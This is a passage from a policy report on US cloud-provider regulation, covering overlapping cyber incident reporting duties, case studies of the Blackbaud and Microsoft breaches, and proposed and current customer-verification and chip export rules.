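| Bank | Serious disruption lasting, or likely to last, four hours or more | As soon as possible | Directly from the bank regulators' rule |
| Broker or investment adviser | Break-in to a system holding customer information | 72 hours after learning of it | Usually the customer's contract, because of Regulation S-P |
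| Hospital | Breach of unsecured patient information | Without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovery | HIPAA and the customer's contract |

All of these arrangements depend to some extent on the customer, and small customers have the least influence. PYMNTS's *Community Banks’ Biggest Third-Party Risk Is the Vendor They Can’t Replace* (2026) describes how a bank without negotiating power can become dependent on a core provider. Community bank executives interviewed in Ni's *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI* (2026) wanted regulatory standards that address the growing risk from their suppliers.

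### Should regulators supervise the largest providers directly?

Supporters of direct supervision argue that a regulator could get information that a small bank can't, and could consider the combined risk to all the banks that use the same provider. The European Union already does this. In November 2025 its financial authorities named 19 technology companies, including parts of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, as critical to the financial sector and placed them under direct oversight.

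The best recent test of the argument came a month earlier, on 20 October 2025, when a fault in AWS's Northern Virginia region disrupted businesses around the world. Users reported problems with the payment app Venmo, the trading platforms Coinbase and Robinhood, and several British banks. AWS traced the failure to a timing error between automated programs that manage internet addresses. The error emptied the address record for DynamoDB, a widely used database service, so other systems couldn't find the database.

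DynamoDB recovered in just under three hours, but customers had trouble starting new virtual servers until that afternoon. AWS's duty to notify a bank therefore depended on which covered services the bank used and how long AWS expected each disruption to last. The outage might have lasted less than four hours for a bank that relied only on DynamoDB, but much longer for one that needed new servers.

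The outage supports Treasury's concern about concentration. Treasury's review had described a similar event in December 2021, when unexpected behaviour in AWS's internal systems congested its network in the same region for several hours. A bank could have reduced its exposure by also running its systems in a second region. But that costs more, and some of AWS's worldwide functions depended on Northern Virginia, which customers might not have known. An examiner could ask AWS for a full account of such dependencies and compare it with what banks assume.

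Supervision might not have prevented the outage. AWS's own engineers had missed the timing error, and a small team of visiting examiners would probably have missed it too. The outage did not cause a financial crisis, although it could have been worse if it had lasted several days or stopped a major payment system.

Closer supervision of providers would also do little to prevent customers' own mistakes. Banks might check a provider less carefully if they believed a regulator had approved it. Providers already worry that intensive inspections create security risks, and another regulator could give them instructions that conflict with those of foreign authorities. Bank regulators would be poorly placed to decide how much reliability hospitals or airlines need.

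Industry groups have generally asked for more efficient supervision. The Independent Community Bankers of America asked for less duplication and better information in its *Response to OCC RFI on Community Banks’ Engagement with Core Service Providers* (2026). The American Bankers Association urged the OCC to modernize how it examines suppliers, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA offers recommendations for improving third-party supervision* (2026).

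The FDIC is working with these and other trade groups on an independent body that would help certify whether suppliers meet federal guidelines (Clark Hill, *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships*, 2026). A draft plan of 21 July, *Banking Innovation Standards Development Organization* (2026), would make the scheme voluntary and mentions cloud infrastructure among the services banks rely on. One certificate could replace many separate reviews by banks, much as FedRAMP does for federal agencies. But the largest providers could opt out and lose little, because banks have few alternatives to them.

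For banking services, the evidence favours regular joint examinations of the largest providers. These would focus on hidden dependencies and recovery tests, and regulators would share more of the findings with client banks. The three bank regulators can already do much of this under the Bank Service Company Act, but they would need more specialist examiners. Congress would have to change the law before the NCUA could join them on equal terms.

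## How often do these duties collide?

A serious attack on a large cloud provider can trigger several federal duties in the same week, but the provider can usually comply with all of them. Nobody has counted how often this happens. The evidence consists of a few well-documented attacks, inventories of rules, and complaints from companies that have to follow them.

### One attack, hour by hour

A hypothetical publicly traded provider rents storage to two civilian federal agencies and thirty banks. It applied for its FedRAMP Class C certification after July 2026, so FedRAMP's new reporting deadlines already apply to it.

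At 2 p.m. on Monday 7 December 2026, the provider's staff conclude that an intruder has copied sensitive records belonging to both agencies and seriously disrupted their work. At 6 p.m. they decide to lock the intruder out by shutting the storage service down until morning, which will interrupt the banks' payments. They finish restoring the agencies' systems at 6 p.m. on Thursday. On Friday, executives decide that the attack is material to investors. The intruder never asks for a ransom.

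| Due | From and to | What starts the clock | Secret or public | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 7 Dec, 3 p.m. | Provider to FedRAMP and both agencies | Conclusion at 2 p.m. that the incident is reportable, with a rating of N4 | Confidential | Yes |
| Every 6 hours until recovery | Provider to FedRAMP and both agencies | The first report | Confidential | Yes |
| Mon 7 Dec, as soon as possible after 6 p.m. | Provider to each affected bank | Decision that the disruption will last four hours or more | Private | Yes |
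| Wed 9 Dec, 8 a.m. | A bank to its main regulator | The bank's own decision, at 8 p.m. on Monday, that the incident is serious | Confidential | Yes |
| Thu 10 Dec, 2 p.m. | Provider to CISA | Reasonable belief, at 2 p.m. on Monday, that a covered incident has occurred | Confidential | No; CIRCIA rule under White House review |
| Thu 10 Dec, 2 p.m. | Provider to a contact at each agency | Discovery of unauthorized access to controlled unclassified information | Confidential | No; proposed in June 2026 |
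| Thu 10 Dec, midnight | Provider to FedRAMP and both agencies | Recovery at 6 p.m. | Confidential | Yes |
| Thu 17 Dec | Provider to investors, on Form 8-K | Decision on 11 December that the incident is material | Public | Yes |

If the provider sends each FedRAMP report at the deadline, it will send a first report, twelve updates and a final report. These would be 14 of its 18 rounds of reporting, even with both pending rules in force. A single demanding regime can therefore create more work during an attack than the overlap between regimes does.

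The table leaves out some reports by other organisations. The two agencies must report to CISA themselves, so CISA would probably know about the attack well before the provider's 72 hours ran out. State laws may also require notices to people whose records the intruder copied.

### Repeated paperwork and real conflicts

The proposed contractor rule would create the clearest duplication. Each agency would learn of the theft through FedRAMP's procedure on Monday afternoon, then receive a second report under the rule by Thursday. The provider would also have to send CISA a third report by the same hour on Thursday, through a separate system.

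The notice to the banks repeats less of what an agency is told, so merging the two notices would save little. A bank needs to know when its payments will work again, while an agency needs to know which records the intruder took.

Meeting one deadline doesn't prevent a provider from meeting another. A provider that must report within one hour and again within 72 hours can do both. The conflict is between the public Form 8-K and the confidential reports. The filing could alert an intruder whom investigators are still watching, and a common reporting form would not prevent that.

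The timetable also makes it easy for a provider to contradict itself. At 3 p.m. on Monday, its staff have had an hour to write down what they know. By the following week, they may have found that the intruder reached more data than they first thought. Early mistakes are normal, but the provider has to correct them everywhere it repeated them.

### Blackbaud: one breach, separate cases

Blackbaud sells cloud software that charities, schools and hospitals use to manage their donors. In February 2020 an intruder logged in with one customer's username and password and then got into other customers' data, according to the FTC's complaint. The intruder took data from more than 13,000 customers. Blackbaud discovered the intruder in May and paid a ransom of 24 bitcoin for a promise to delete the data.

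On 16 July 2020 Blackbaud told customers that the intruder had not reached bank account details or Social Security numbers. According to the SEC's order, employees learned within days that this was false, but they didn't tell the executives responsible for public filings, and the company had no adequate procedure for making sure they did. Its August report to investors omitted the theft of this data and described such a loss as only a possibility. Blackbaud corrected the record in a Form 8-K on 29 September.

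| Enforcer | Date | Main findings or allegations | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | 9 March 2023 | Misleading statements to investors; poor procedures for telling executives about the breach | $3 million penalty |
| 49 states and the District of Columbia | 5 October 2023 | Weak security; slow and incomplete notice to customers | $49.5 million; security improvements; outside assessments for seven years |
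| FTC | Proposed 1 February 2024; final 20 May 2024 | Weak security; keeping data for too long; late and inaccurate notice | No fine; deletion of unneeded data; a security programme; notice of future breaches |
| California | 14 June 2024 | Weak security; misleading statements about the breach | $6.75 million; security improvements |

Blackbaud settled every case, and it did not admit the SEC's findings or the FTC's allegations.

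The SEC's case needed evidence the others did not, such as what executives knew when they signed the August report. The FTC and the states largely investigated the same conduct and asked for similar improvements, which comes close to duplication. Still, the states obtained money the FTC did not, and the FTC ordered the company to delete old data it should not have kept.

The states collected about 95% of the $59.25 million Blackbaud paid, so merging every federal regime would have left most of that bill in place. The settlements were also slow, coming almost three to just over four years after Blackbaud discovered the intruder. A single enforcer might have finished sooner, but there is no way to tell from this case.

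Item 1.05 and CIRCIA did not exist in 2020, so no federal agency accused Blackbaud of missing a deadline under either. Much of the company's trouble came from giving customers and investors the same false reassurance. A reliable way to get bad news to executives would have helped it more than a common reporting form, although it would still have faced complaints about weak security.

### Microsoft: two audiences for one attack

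On 12 January 2024 Microsoft detected intruders in its corporate email. They belonged to the group that the US government blames for the SolarWinds attack and links to Russia's foreign intelligence service. In November 2023 they had broken into an old test account by trying common passwords on many accounts. From there they reached the mailboxes of some senior executives and of employees in the security and legal teams.

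Microsoft filed a Form 8-K under Item 1.05 on 19 January, four business days after it detected the attack. It said the attack had not materially affected its operations and that it had not yet determined whether its finances would suffer, so the rule did not yet require a filing. That May, the head of the SEC's corporate finance division asked companies to use another part of the form for incidents they had not found to be material, so investors could tell which ones were serious.

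On 8 March Microsoft amended the filing to say that the group had used information from the stolen emails to gain, or try to gain, access to source code and internal systems. Microsoft had therefore disclosed the attack publicly while the intruders were still active, the situation that critics of the SEC's rule warn about. There is no public evidence that the filing made the attack worse.

The intruders had taken emails between government agencies and Microsoft, some of which contained passwords or other log-in details. On 2 April CISA issued an emergency directive telling federal civilian agencies to examine the stolen emails and change any exposed credentials. The directive, which CISA published nine days later, placed no duty on Microsoft.

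Investors could not have learned from the January SEC filing which agencies needed to change their passwords. A list of those passwords would have been useless to most investors and dangerous to publish. The filing and the CISA directive therefore overlapped only in subject. The intruders took the messages from Microsoft's own mailboxes, not from a cloud service the agencies rented, so a report limited to FedRAMP-certified services might have missed the theft.

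### What the counts of rules measure

The best-known figure for overlap is the Department of Homeland Security's September 2023 count of 52 federal requirements to report cyber incidents. The count appeared in a report to Congress that DHS prepared with 33 federal agencies, according to The Record's *DHS floats single cyber incident reporting portal*. Skadden's *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes* (2023) explains that 22 agencies ran the 45 requirements already in force, and the other seven were only proposals.

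No company faces all 52 rules, which cover very different industries. The department counted rules, not the companies subject to several of them. The total rises by five whether one bank has five duties, which would be strong evidence of overlap, or five industries have one duty each, which would not be.

GAO found that 48 regulations in force in 2026, from 27 agencies, required incident reports. It generally counted each part of the federal rulebook as one regulation, so its total doesn't show that the number rose from 45. It also made judgement calls and warned that another team might not get exactly the same results. It left out reporting duties that some regulations borrow from FISMA, so it may have understated what federal contractors must report.

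The figures differ greatly by industry:

| Sector | Cybersecurity regulations | Regulations that require incident reports |
|---|---|---|
| Financial services | 19 | 15 |
| Transportation | 22 | 11 |
| Information technology | 15 | 7 |
| Energy | 19 | 2 |
| Communications | 8 | 1 |

Cloud providers fall mainly under information technology, where almost all the rules come from government contracts. A provider that sells to several agencies may therefore have to report to each of them, while one with no federal customers may face none of those seven rules.

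The number of rules is also a poor guide to how often companies use them. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* cites a count from the body that sets reliability standards for the electric grid. Companies filed sixteen reports under its incident-reporting standard in four years, and none described an incident in the most serious category. The count covers electricity rather than cloud computing, but it shows that a rule can apply all year and rarely require a report.

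### Who says the rules are a problem

In August 2023 the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy, asked the public about "opportunities for and obstacles to" harmonizing the rules. It received 86 responses from 11 of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity: Considerations on Regulatory Harmonization* (2026) notes that the office found an "overwhelming consensus" that inconsistent rules harmed security and competitiveness.

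Anyone could respond, so the consensus was only among those who chose to. They included trade associations whose members would save money if the rules were simpler. A company that found the rules easy to follow had little reason to take part. The question was also worded as if harmonization were worth pursuing.

GAO then held four panel discussions with industry representatives:

| Date | Participants | Sectors | Meaning of "a few" |
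|---|---|---|---|
| 28 and 29 May 2025 (two panels) | 12 | Several | Two to four people |
| 17 September 2025 | 7 | Seven, with one person each, including information technology | One or two people |
| 16 July 2026 | 6 | Energy, financial services and health care, with two people each | One or two people |

GAO released the results from July 2026 on 28 September as its third report of industry views. Geller (2026) wrote in *GAO report spotlights industry's concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations* that participants said the rules made their jobs much harder. According to Ampyx Cyber, most said their own sector's rules conflicted with either the proposed CIRCIA rule or the SEC's disclosure rule.

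GAO chose these six participants from organisations that had already commented on the CIRCIA proposal or answered the White House consultation. This was a sensible way to find people who knew the rules, but it meant GAO was partly hearing from the same critics again. *GAO report on cybersecurity reg harmonization includes credit union perspective*, from America's Credit Unions, says one of the trade group's directors sat on the September 2025 panel and recommended harmonizing incident reports.

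Financial services participants in the 2026 panel described reporting the same incident to the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) within 72 hours, to CISA within 24 to 72 hours under the proposed rule, and under the SEC's rules within four business days. But it would be unusual for one institution to owe both the NCUA report and the SEC's Form 8-K, because credit unions are owned by their members and don't normally have publicly traded shares. The participants may have been describing the whole industry's duties, or a more complicated group of companies.

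GAO wrote that one participant in the September 2025 panel was from a sector that already had to report incidents to its regulator within an hour, and that CIRCIA would add a report within 72 hours. A company can comply with both, though doing so takes extra work.

These complaints deserve some weight despite the participants' self-interest, because they were consistent across industries and officials with less to gain agreed. Robert Silvers, who led the Homeland Security review, called the reporting requirements "too much of a patchwork" in Insurance Journal's *US Federal Agencies Aim to Streamline ‘Hodgepodge’ of Cyber Reporting Rules* (2023). Harry Coker, a former National Cyber Director, thought the system was becoming more fragmented.

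### How much time does compliance take?

The most often repeated figure comes from the May 2025 panels, where "a few" participants said their staff spent upwards of 50% of their time complying with cybersecurity regulations. Under GAO's definition, "a few" means two to four of the 12 participants. GAO did not check their time records, and it promised confidentiality, so readers can't tell which companies or industries they meant.

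The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks and campaigns for lighter rules, surveyed its members and obtained similar figures. It told Congress that chief information security officers spent 30% to 50% of their time on compliance and dealing with examiners, and their teams spent as much as 70%. These figures are a poor guide to a cloud provider's workload because large banks face more examinations than almost any other business.

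Both figures cover all compliance work, much of which would exist even under a single, consistent rule. Checking that former employees can no longer log in, for example, is compliance work, but it also makes the company safer. To isolate the burden of fragmentation, a survey would have to measure how much of the work repeated something already done for another agency.

GAO has better evidence about state governments. In its June 2024 testimony, it compared four federal agencies' rules and found that between 49% and 79% of each agency's requirements had parameters that conflicted with those of the others. State officials also reported spending extra staff hours on the differences. The conflict is easier to verify than a panellist's estimate because GAO compared the text of the requirements, but GAO did not study cloud providers.

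Estimates of staff time may also be going out of date. Healey and Pearl argue in *AI Can (Mostly) Solve Cyber Regulatory Harmonization and Efficiency* (2026) that AI can now absorb much of the cost of duplicative and burdensome rules. This seems plausible for filling out five forms from one set of facts. AI would help less with deciding whether an attack is material, or with complying when one rule requires keeping an attack secret and another requires announcing it.

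### Has anyone measured the harm to security?

No published study appears to have measured whether overlapping rules make attacks more likely or more damaging. GAO acknowledged that the rules' effect on industry was difficult to estimate. The Congressional Research Service was writing about only three sets of rules, all within a single department, but it found "no clear account of the scope of the problem" and couldn't tell how many facilities would be subject to more than one set.

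A useful study might compare how quickly similar companies with different numbers of duties removed intruders. It could also record how many hours each company spent on reports in the first three days of an attack, and whether the people writing them would otherwise have been working to remove the intruder. Without such data, we can't rule out either that lawyers do most of the reporting and security barely suffers, or that a small provider with two security engineers loses one of them to reporting for a week.

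Such a study would need to include the rules' benefits. In the May 2025 panels, a few participants told GAO that executives had been reluctant to pay for security before federal rules required it. The rules could therefore improve protection overall, even though compliance takes time.

The evidence about cloud providers is weaker still. Only one person on the September 2025 panel represented the information technology sector, and nobody did in July 2026. That sector also includes companies that don't rent out computing. The closest thing to evidence about providers is GAO's observation that technology contractors may have to send similar security documents to several agencies.

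### Separate reports for separate purposes

Some regulators think separate reports are justified. The Coast Guard requires ships and ports to report incidents to its own response centre and declined to adopt CISA's proposed definition. It said the two agencies' reports serve "complementary but distinct operational purposes". If malicious software disables a crane, the port may need help within minutes, while CISA may be looking for the same software at a hospital.

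This reply works well for the Microsoft attack and for most of the hypothetical timeline. Investors, banks and federal agencies need different facts at different times. But that doesn't justify asking for the same facts in a different format, or requiring two reports to one agency about one theft. Splitting reports among agencies can leave each with only part of the information, which weakens one of the main reasons for collecting them. Nick Leiserson, a former official at the Office of the National Cyber Director, argued that the trade-off is "entirely within the government", because agencies could solve the problem by coordinating. That is probably true of duplicate confidential reports, but not of public disclosure.

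CISA could collect some of the missing evidence once CIRCIA reporting begins. It could ask each company which other agencies it had told about the incident, and how long the reports took to prepare. The answers would make it possible to count how often cloud providers' duties actually collide, instead of counting the rules.

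## What would a customer verification rule require?

The Commerce Department proposed a customer verification rule on 29 January 2024. It would require American companies that rent out IaaS to collect basic details from every customer, verify the identity of foreign ones, and find out who owns or controls them. Almost three years later, the rule is not in force. But since 19 November 2026, a separate Commerce rule on AI chips has given some data centre operators a strong reason to investigate who owns their customers.

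### How the proposal came about

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended. The order, *Taking Additional Steps to Address the National Emergency*, describes foreign hackers who rent American servers, use them for attacks, and move to new servers before investigators can get the evidence. Foreign resellers make these hackers harder to trace. CIRCIA would rarely require a provider to report such attacks.

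The order gave Commerce 180 days to propose identity checks for foreign customers. Commerce published a list of questions in September 2021, received 21 comments, and took until January 2024 to publish a draft rule. In the meantime, the Biden administration included customer checks in its March 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy. Large providers responded by sending the president a critical report, which Amazon co-led, according to The Record.

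President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI, signed in October 2023, gave the planned rule a second purpose by requiring Commerce to make providers report foreign customers who train certain powerful AI models. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, connected this reporting to the export controls on AI chips. GZERO Media's *Enter the cloud wars* quotes her as saying, "Those chips are in American cloud data centers." She wanted to stop China and others from using the chips to train models.

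The 2024 proposal was meant both to catch hackers and to control AI training, which call for rather different rules. A rule aimed at hackers has to cover an enormous number of small accounts, because a hacker may need only one cheap server for a week. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of chips, so a rule for AI training could exempt nearly every customer.

### Which companies the proposal would cover

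The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, made the proposal in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). A provider would be any "United States person" that offers IaaS, even as a free trial. "United States person" covers American companies, their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States.

Under BIS's broad reading, IaaS would include content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their visitors, and proxy services, which relay internet traffic. It would also include domain name resolution, which turns a web address into a numerical one, but not domain name registration. This stretches the usual meaning of IaaS, in which customers install their own software, since someone using a proxy service may install none.

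American resellers would count as providers and need their own checks, though they could adopt the programme of the provider whose service they resell. Foreign subsidiaries of American providers would not count as providers. An Irish subsidiary, for example, might still face checks as a foreign reseller if it rented out its parent's machines.

The definition depends on what a company sells, not on its size, so the hypothetical thirty-employee company that rents out AI chips would have to comply, even though few of the existing rules apply to it.

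### Checking a customer

Each provider would have to write a Customer Identification Program, a document explaining how it collects, checks and protects information about its customers. If a Polish software company applied to rent ten servers, the provider would have to collect the company's name, address, email address, telephone number, payment method and source of payment, and the IP addresses it uses to access the account. Order 13984 also lists a national identification number, but BIS left that out because it considered the requirement unduly burdensome and unnecessary.

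The provider would then have to identify the company's beneficial owners, meaning individuals who own or control at least 25% of the company or exercise "substantial control" over it. BIS asked for comments on the phrase "substantial control". If two founders own 40% each and a dozen employees share the rest, the provider would check both founders, plus anyone else with substantial control. It would also check any beneficial owner who joined the account later.

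The provider would have to verify identity well enough to form a "reasonable belief" about who the customer really is. It could use documents, other methods or both, depending on the risk. The provider would have to specify in its programme when it will refuse an account, monitor one more closely while checks continue, or close one. It would also have to give legitimate customers who fail the checks a way to resolve the problem. It would keep the records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account.

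Americans would have to supply the same basic details as foreign customers, because the provider needs them to work out who is foreign. But the provider wouldn't normally have to verify the details Americans give. A foreign hacker who poses as an American and pays with a stolen card could therefore avoid verification, unless something such as his internet address revealed that he was foreign. BIS asked whether the required details would be enough to tell foreign customers from American ones.

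Some commenters on the 2021 questions thought customer verification would fail because skilled attackers can get around identity checks. They are probably right about the most capable groups. But checks could make renting servers slower and riskier for less capable attackers, and would leave investigators a record to start from. The proposal would also raise a low standard. Commenters reported that providers had no uniform practice and normally asked only for an email address and a payment method.

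### Foreign resellers and yearly certification

A provider could do business with a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran an identification programme that met the same standards. Commerce could demand a copy of that programme, and the provider would have ten days to hand it over. If the provider received evidence that a reseller wasn't running its programme, or evidence of malicious activity, it would have to report the activity, close the accounts involved and end the relationship within 30 days.

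The rule would make the provider responsible for companies it doesn't control. A reseller in another country may have its own resellers, and local privacy law may limit what it can tell the provider. BIS recognized that ending contracts might be difficult and asked for comments on this.

Every year the provider would have to certify to Commerce that it had reviewed and updated its programme to reflect new services and threats. It would also have to state how often it had failed to verify a foreign customer in the previous calendar year, and record what happened in each case. Commerce could inspect a written description of the programme and point out weaknesses. Commerce had not decided whether to approve programmes in advance or require audits, and asked about both.

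Providers would probably have had a year to comply after a final rule. A provider that failed to set up a programme or file a certification would violate the rule. Mistakes would likely lead to civil penalties, and deliberate breaches could lead to criminal ones.

### The exemption for deterring abuse

A provider could seek an exemption from the identification requirements by showing Commerce that it follows security best practices that deter abuse of its service. The Commerce Secretary would consult the Defense, Justice and Homeland Security departments and the Director of National Intelligence before deciding. An exemption could cover a whole provider, one type of account or a particular foreign reseller.

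The exemption is sensible in principle, because a provider that quickly detects and removes hackers may do more good than one that keeps copies of their passports. Its practical value would depend on the standard, which BIS had not written. BIS asked whether suitable best practices existed and mentioned better logging of activity on a provider's systems as a possible example. A large provider with a mature security team would find such a standard easier to meet than the thirty-employee company would.

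### Restricting accounts and reporting AI training

The proposal also sets out how Commerce could use two "special measures" to order providers to block or limit certain customers. The first applies to a country. If a significant number of people there use American IaaS for malicious activity, or offer it to others who do, Commerce could prohibit or set conditions on accounts for anyone located there. The second applies to a particular foreign person or company with a pattern of such conduct.

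Before imposing the measure, Commerce would investigate and consult other departments. It would have to consider how much legitimate business the measure would disrupt and whether American providers would be put at a significant disadvantage. Its decision would take effect 30 days after publication. A country-wide ban could still shut out thousands of innocent customers. Commenters also warned that foreign customers might move to providers based outside the United States.

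The AI part of the proposal covers any model that could help with cyberattacks and meets technical conditions that Commerce would publish and update, such as the amount of computing used to train it. If a provider knew that a transaction could allow a foreign customer to train such a model, the provider would have to report the training run and the customer's identifying details. Foreign resellers would have to send similar reports through the provider.

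An IaaS provider often can't see what a customer is running. But "knowledge" in the proposal includes awareness that something is highly probable, and deliberately ignoring the facts doesn't exempt a provider. A provider that rented thousands of AI chips to one foreign laboratory for several months would have trouble claiming it suspected nothing.

### What became of the proposal

When the comment period closed on 29 April 2024, Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, expected final rules by the end of that year. Commerce did not issue them by then, and it does not appear to have finalized or formally withdrawn the proposal since, so the proposal is best described as dormant. On 8 December 2026, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was still asking the government to make cloud companies screen customers who develop AI, according to The News International's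 *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026), which suggests that no general rule existed.

The rule lost part of its legal basis in January 2025, when President Trump revoked Biden's AI order. Trump does not appear to have revoked his own 2021 order.

| Part of the proposal | Main legal basis | Does the basis survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying foreign customers and keeping records | Order 13984 | Apparently yes |
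| Exemptions for providers that deter abuse | Order 13984 | Apparently yes |
| Restrictions on accounts | Order 13984 | Apparently yes |
| Identification programmes at foreign resellers | Order 14110 | No, though Order 13984 mentions resellers and sub-lessees |
| Reports on training large AI models | Order 14110 | No |

Commerce could probably still adopt a rule requiring cloud providers to identify their foreign customers without a new order from the president. It would have a much weaker case for requiring the AI reports, because Order 13984 is about malicious cyber activity and does not mention AI. Both orders relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president broad powers over foreign transactions during a declared national emergency. A president could therefore restore the AI part with another order, and a later president could revoke it again.

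### What the November 2026 rule adds

For years, a company that could not buy advanced American chips could often rent them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that export controls did not cover providing computing power over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company could therefore lawfully use chips in a third country's data centre even if nobody could ship those chips to China without a licence. The new rule is meant to close this route, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

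BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which means that it already binds companies while BIS takes comments, in this case until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the test. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips and related equipment if it knows that:

- the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 "aggregate total processing performance" to certain companies; and
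- those companies have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China.

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), an earlier chip rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, defines total processing performance as a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is working with. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip from 2022, can perform about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 16,000. The threshold therefore equals about 750 H100s, or about 330 of Nvidia's faster B200s. An ordinary business would rent far fewer chips than that, though a leading AI company uses far more.

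### Why an export rule makes operators study ownership

A data centre in Norway with 5,000 H100s might rent 400 to the Singapore office of a Chinese company and 400 to a Dutch start-up whose ultimate parent is in Shenzhen. Neither customer has a Chinese address or reaches the threshold alone. But the threshold appears to count all such customers together, and 800 H100s score about 12,800,000. A supplier that knows about this arrangement needs a licence to ship the chips.

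The supplier will therefore want to know who the data centre's customers are, and the operator will have to find out who owns those customers. Checking only the largest customers might not be enough, since several small ones could add up. Computing in several buildings can also count toward the total if the operator links them into a single system that shares work and data. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the computing that serves these customers separate from the rest.

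An operator has to keep checking after the chips arrive, because new customers can change how it uses them. If that takes it over the threshold, it may then need a licence. Data centres that were already over the threshold before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.

Exporters already had to check the headquarters and ultimate parent of the company receiving advanced chips, as CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026) explains. The new rule extends this check to companies that rent the chips. BIS had also required customer checks for one narrower set of licences. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, one condition for certain chip exports to China is that the recipient uses "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep out unauthorized remote users.

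The November rule is still much narrower than a general identification rule. It doesn't prescribe which details to collect or require a yearly certification, and it doesn't apply to a hacker renting one ordinary server. It also appears not to cover chips that stay in the United States, because the licence requirement depends on exporting them or transferring them abroad. The 2024 proposal would have covered a Chinese-owned company renting H100s in Virginia, but this rule gives the Virginia operator no similar reason to check its customer.

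### Checks that providers already make

American companies, including cloud providers, may not do business with people and organisations under Treasury blocking sanctions. Providers commonly compare customers' names with the sanctions lists, but that isn't enough, because the ban also covers any company at least half owned by sanctioned parties. The research company Kharon explains that direct and indirect stakes both count, and that Treasury adds together the stakes of different sanctioned owners. If one sanctioned person owns 30% of a company and another owns 25%, a provider must refuse its business even though neither owns half.

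Treasury does not tell providers exactly how to screen customers. Comparing names is good at catching customers who give their real names but much weaker against those who lie, because it does not prove that the name given is the customer's own.

The Department of Justice's *Provisions Pertaining to Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data* (2024) adds another check. It prohibits some transactions, and restricts others, that would give "countries of concern" or people and companies connected to them access to government-related data or large amounts of Americans' sensitive data. If a provider hired a contractor to maintain a database of American health records, it would have to find out, for instance, whether a Chinese company owned most of the contractor. Renting an empty server to that Chinese company normally wouldn't raise the issue, because the rental wouldn't give it access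 to Americans' data.

A provider could thus have to ask four different questions about ownership:

| Rule | What the company needs to know | In force? |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury sanctions | Do sanctioned parties together own at least 50% of the customer? | Yes |
| Justice Department data rule | Does anyone getting access to sensitive American data have certain ties to a country of concern, such as 50% ownership? | Yes |
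| November 2026 chip rule | Where are the headquarters of the customer and its ultimate parent? | Yes |
| 2024 proposal | Which individuals own at least 25% of the customer or substantially control it? | No |

Checking a customer's ownership under one rule often won't settle its status under another. If five sanctioned people each own 11% of a company, sanctions apply to it, but none of them reaches the proposal's 25% threshold. A large Chinese company with scattered shareholders might have no 25% owner, yet its subsidiaries would clearly count under the chip rule.

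### Microsoft's call for mandatory checks

Microsoft has favoured some form of customer verification for several years. In May 2023 it proposed that AI companies should "know one's cloud, one's customers, and one's content" (Fortune, *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency*, 2023). But in April 2024 it asked Commerce to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" from the department's proposal (Friedman, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*, 2024).

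Microsoft returned to the subject on 8 December 2026 in *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), which asks governments to expand "risk-based Know Your Customer measures". Providers would identify who is obtaining either "frontier-scale compute" (the amounts of computing that the most advanced AI requires) or special access to high-risk AI capabilities, and establish who ultimately controls that access. They would then watch for signs that the customer was evading the rules, was misusing the service or had been hacked. Giella (2026), in *Microsoft warns AI companies can't be trusted to police themselves*, lists a legal requirement for cloud providers to know their AI customers among the steps Microsoft wants federal lawmakers to take.

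Microsoft's plan is narrower than the 2024 proposal in that it concentrates on large or dangerous uses and would leave most small accounts alone. It is broader in other ways. Microsoft's summary of the plan does not limit the checks to foreign customers, and it calls for them at several points in the AI industry, including the companies that offer access to models. Microsoft also wants governments to agree on minimum standards for verifying customers and their owners, so that criminals can't pick the country with the weakest checks.

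According to The News International, Smith argues that checks by cloud providers would be especially useful for open-weight models. Anyone can download and modify such a model, so its developer can't turn away a dangerous user, but a cloud provider can if the user needs to rent a lot of computing power to run or retrain it. The checks would not affect someone who owns enough chips.

Microsoft has a commercial interest in this proposal. It already has staff to investigate customers, while a small competitor might have to hire them. A rule limited to very large purchases would also spare Microsoft from checking most of its customers. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, and its focus on scale fits the problem of AI training well. But it would do little about the hackers who prompted Order 13984, since they rarely need frontier-scale computing.

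Smith wants Congress to pass a bipartisan law in the first half of 2027, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft AI Safety Can't Wait*. Lawmakers could borrow from *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025), a Vanderbilt University paper that discusses know-your-customer requirements and includes sample legislative text for regulating the cloud industry. Congress does not appear to have enacted anything like that text.

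## Would customer verification make fragmentation worse?

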